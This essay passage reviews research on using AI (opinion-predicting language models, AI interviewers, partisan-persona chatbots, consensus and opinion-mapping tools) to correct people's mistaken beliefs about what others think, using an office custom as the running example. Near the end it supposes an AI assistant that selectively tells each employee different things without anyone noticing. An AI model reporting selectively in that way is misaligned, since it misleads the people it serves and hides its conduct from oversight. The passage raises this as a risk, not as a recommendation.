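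The ranking of the models also changed with the subject. When Powdthavee and Geiger asked about 24 American climate policies, Llama was off by 3.7 points on average, Claude by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini by 17. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answers. These models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, but someone studying a new subject would still need some survey data to know which model to trust.

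The more basic limitation is that the models predicted only people's guesses. Correcting people's mistake requires telling them the actual level of support, and that figure still came from a survey. A researcher already running that survey can also ask respondents for their guesses at little extra expense. Predictions would help most in deciding where to run the survey, and Powdthavee and Geiger suggest using them that way. They did not test whether the predictions make corrections more effective.

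### Private interviews with an AI

Measuring actual support for a norm requires honest answers, which people may give more readily to a machine than to a person. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for sensitive subjects on which people might give a human interviewer the socially acceptable answer.

Respondents seem to accept AI interviewers. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive subjects such as personal finances and crime with an AI as with a person, but only six people in the second round and none in the first said they were more comfortable with the AI. Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt less social pressure because no person was listening and because the bot never seemed confused or impatient. Others gave shallower answers because, without a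 human listener, they felt no obligation to be engaging.

Employees may feel comfortable with an AI interviewer without answering it honestly. To test this, the company could randomly assign employees to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a list experiment. If 45 per cent told the human that they wanted the late evenings to end, 68 per cent told the AI and the list experiment gave an estimate of 70 per cent, the AI would have removed nearly all of the concealment. If only 47 per cent told the AI, employees would probably be assuming that their answers would reach their boss.

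An AI interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, which a standard questionnaire can't. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), such interviews brought out reasons and arguments that a detailed conventional survey had missed. In the office, interviews like these could distinguish employees who want the custom abolished from those who would like to be home earlier but think the office should stay open.

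Gathering opinions does not change what people believe about one another until someone publishes the results. These studies tested ways of gathering opinions but did not tell respondents what the others had said.

### Chatbots that speak for other people

The best evidence that an AI can correct beliefs about others comes from American politics. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed such products, but Republicans moderately favoured them. Republicans were nearly right about Democrats.

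Each participant then spent ten minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which had instructions to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, participants' estimates were on average 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale, and Democrats improved the most. This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions for longer.

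The chatbots were not accurate themselves. The Republican one scored 3.1 out of 5 for environmental attitudes, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. The Democratic one was too extreme in the other direction. The Republican chatbot still helped because its score was closer to the real Republican average than most Democrats' estimates were.

An inaccurate chatbot can mislead people whose own estimates were more accurate. Suppose that 20 per cent of employees in an office support a custom and a chatbot implies that 40 per cent do. An employee who had guessed 70 per cent and moves halfway towards the chatbot's figure ends up at 55 per cent, which is closer to the truth. A colleague who had guessed 25 per cent and also moves halfway ends up at 32.5 per cent, which is further from it.

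In a separate experiment, people who had talked about immigration with a chatbot representing the other side were more willing to talk to a real opponent. Sixty-seven per cent chose a three-minute conversation with an opponent over three minutes of contemplating their own death, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. The chats also made participants feel warmer towards the other party, but most of this effect was gone within a week.

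These people were wrong about a rival group, and correcting a group's mistaken beliefs about itself may work differently. Democrats had little to fear from one another if Republicans turned out to like green products. An employee who learns that her colleagues dislike the late evenings also learns something about what will happen if she leaves. If its designers based it on confidential interviews, a chatbot could explain how many colleagues dislike the late evenings and why. Lira Luttges and colleagues expect that chatbots calibrated against real survey data would be more accurate than the ones they used.

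### Group statements and opinion maps

Other tools show a group what its members think. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, collects each member's written opinion on a question and drafts statements that the group might endorse. Members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system revises it. In tests in Britain, participants tended to prefer its statements to those written by human mediators, and their positions moved closer together.

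These findings are about people's own views and what they thought of the statements. A member who sees that everyone endorsed a statement learns something about the others, but possibly not much. In the office, nearly everyone might endorse "Late evenings suit some of us better than others, and managers should review them". An employee could agree with that and still wrongly believe that 66 of her colleagues like the custom, because a statement written to win wide agreement may leave out how many people like it.

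Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, comes closer to a norm correction. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to one another, so the most argumentative people have less chance to dominate. The software groups people who vote alike and shows how each group voted, which can reveal agreement between groups that thought they had nothing in common. Everyone can see the same results, which could also help make them common knowledge.

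But people choose whether to take part. If 30 of the 100 employees vote and 24 of them want the custom to end, the map will show 80 per cent opposition when the true figure is 70. If most of the 30 supported the custom, the map would show a majority in favour and reinforce the false belief that most employees want to keep it.

A statement can be popular, or a map clear, without making people's beliefs about others more accurate. To test whether either one improves accuracy, researchers could ask all participants to guess how many others hold a view, show the statement or map to a random half, and ask everyone again a few weeks later.

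### False figures and lost trust

To save time, a company might ask a language model what its employees think instead of surveying them. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared simulated opinions with data from America in One Room, a project that brought voters together to deliberate. It found systematic biases and warns against simulating opinion without checking it against real answers. A simulated figure is especially risky in a norm correction, because the people who receive it have already misjudged what others think and can't tell whether the figure is right.

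Fake accounts also make accurate corrections less effective, because people learn to distrust published opinion. Suppose an employee thinks 66 per cent of her colleagues support the custom, and the company publishes the true figure, 30 per cent. If she gives the published figure 80 per cent of the weight, her estimate falls to about 37 per cent. If distrust leads her to give it only 20 per cent, her estimate falls to about 59 per cent, and she still thinks most of her colleagues support the custom.

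Schroeder and colleagues add that people may mistake real users for bots. This would be a particular problem for a group in pluralistic ignorance, because the first members to speak honestly will sound unusual. Others could dismiss them as fake and go on believing that no real member shares their private view. The researchers recommend labeling suspicious accounts, which might reduce the confusion, but mislabeling a real dissenter would add to it.

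### Privacy, and who decides what to correct

People who confide in an interviewer need protection whether or not they feel exposed. *Disclose with Care* (2026) describes an interview chatbot that let participants edit their answers afterwards to remove private details. Participants who also received suggestions from an AI removed more, but felt no more in control than the others. An employee's belief that her answers are safe is therefore poor evidence that they are.

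Publishing totals instead of individual answers does not always keep those answers private. If all ten members of a team oppose the late evenings, a report of 100 per cent opposition reveals what each of them said. If nine do, the tenth learns that she is alone, and the others may be able to work out who she is. Reporting only on the whole office would protect them better, but it may have less effect on what they do, because the team may be the reference group that matters to them.

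Someone also has to choose which mistakes to correct. Suppose a company surveys its staff about ten customs and finds that they underestimate support for five and overestimate it for the other five. If it publishes only the results for the first five, every figure will be true, and employees will judge support for those customs more accurately. But they will still overestimate support for the other five, which they might have abandoned had they known the truth.

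An AI assistant that talks to each employee separately could make this kind of selective reporting hard to notice, because nobody would see what it had told the others or left out. Publishing everything is also risky, because some hidden opinions are hostile to other people, as the American experiments on xenophobia showed. For ordinary customs such as working hours, the company could let employees help choose the questions and promise, before anyone has seen the answers, to publish them all.
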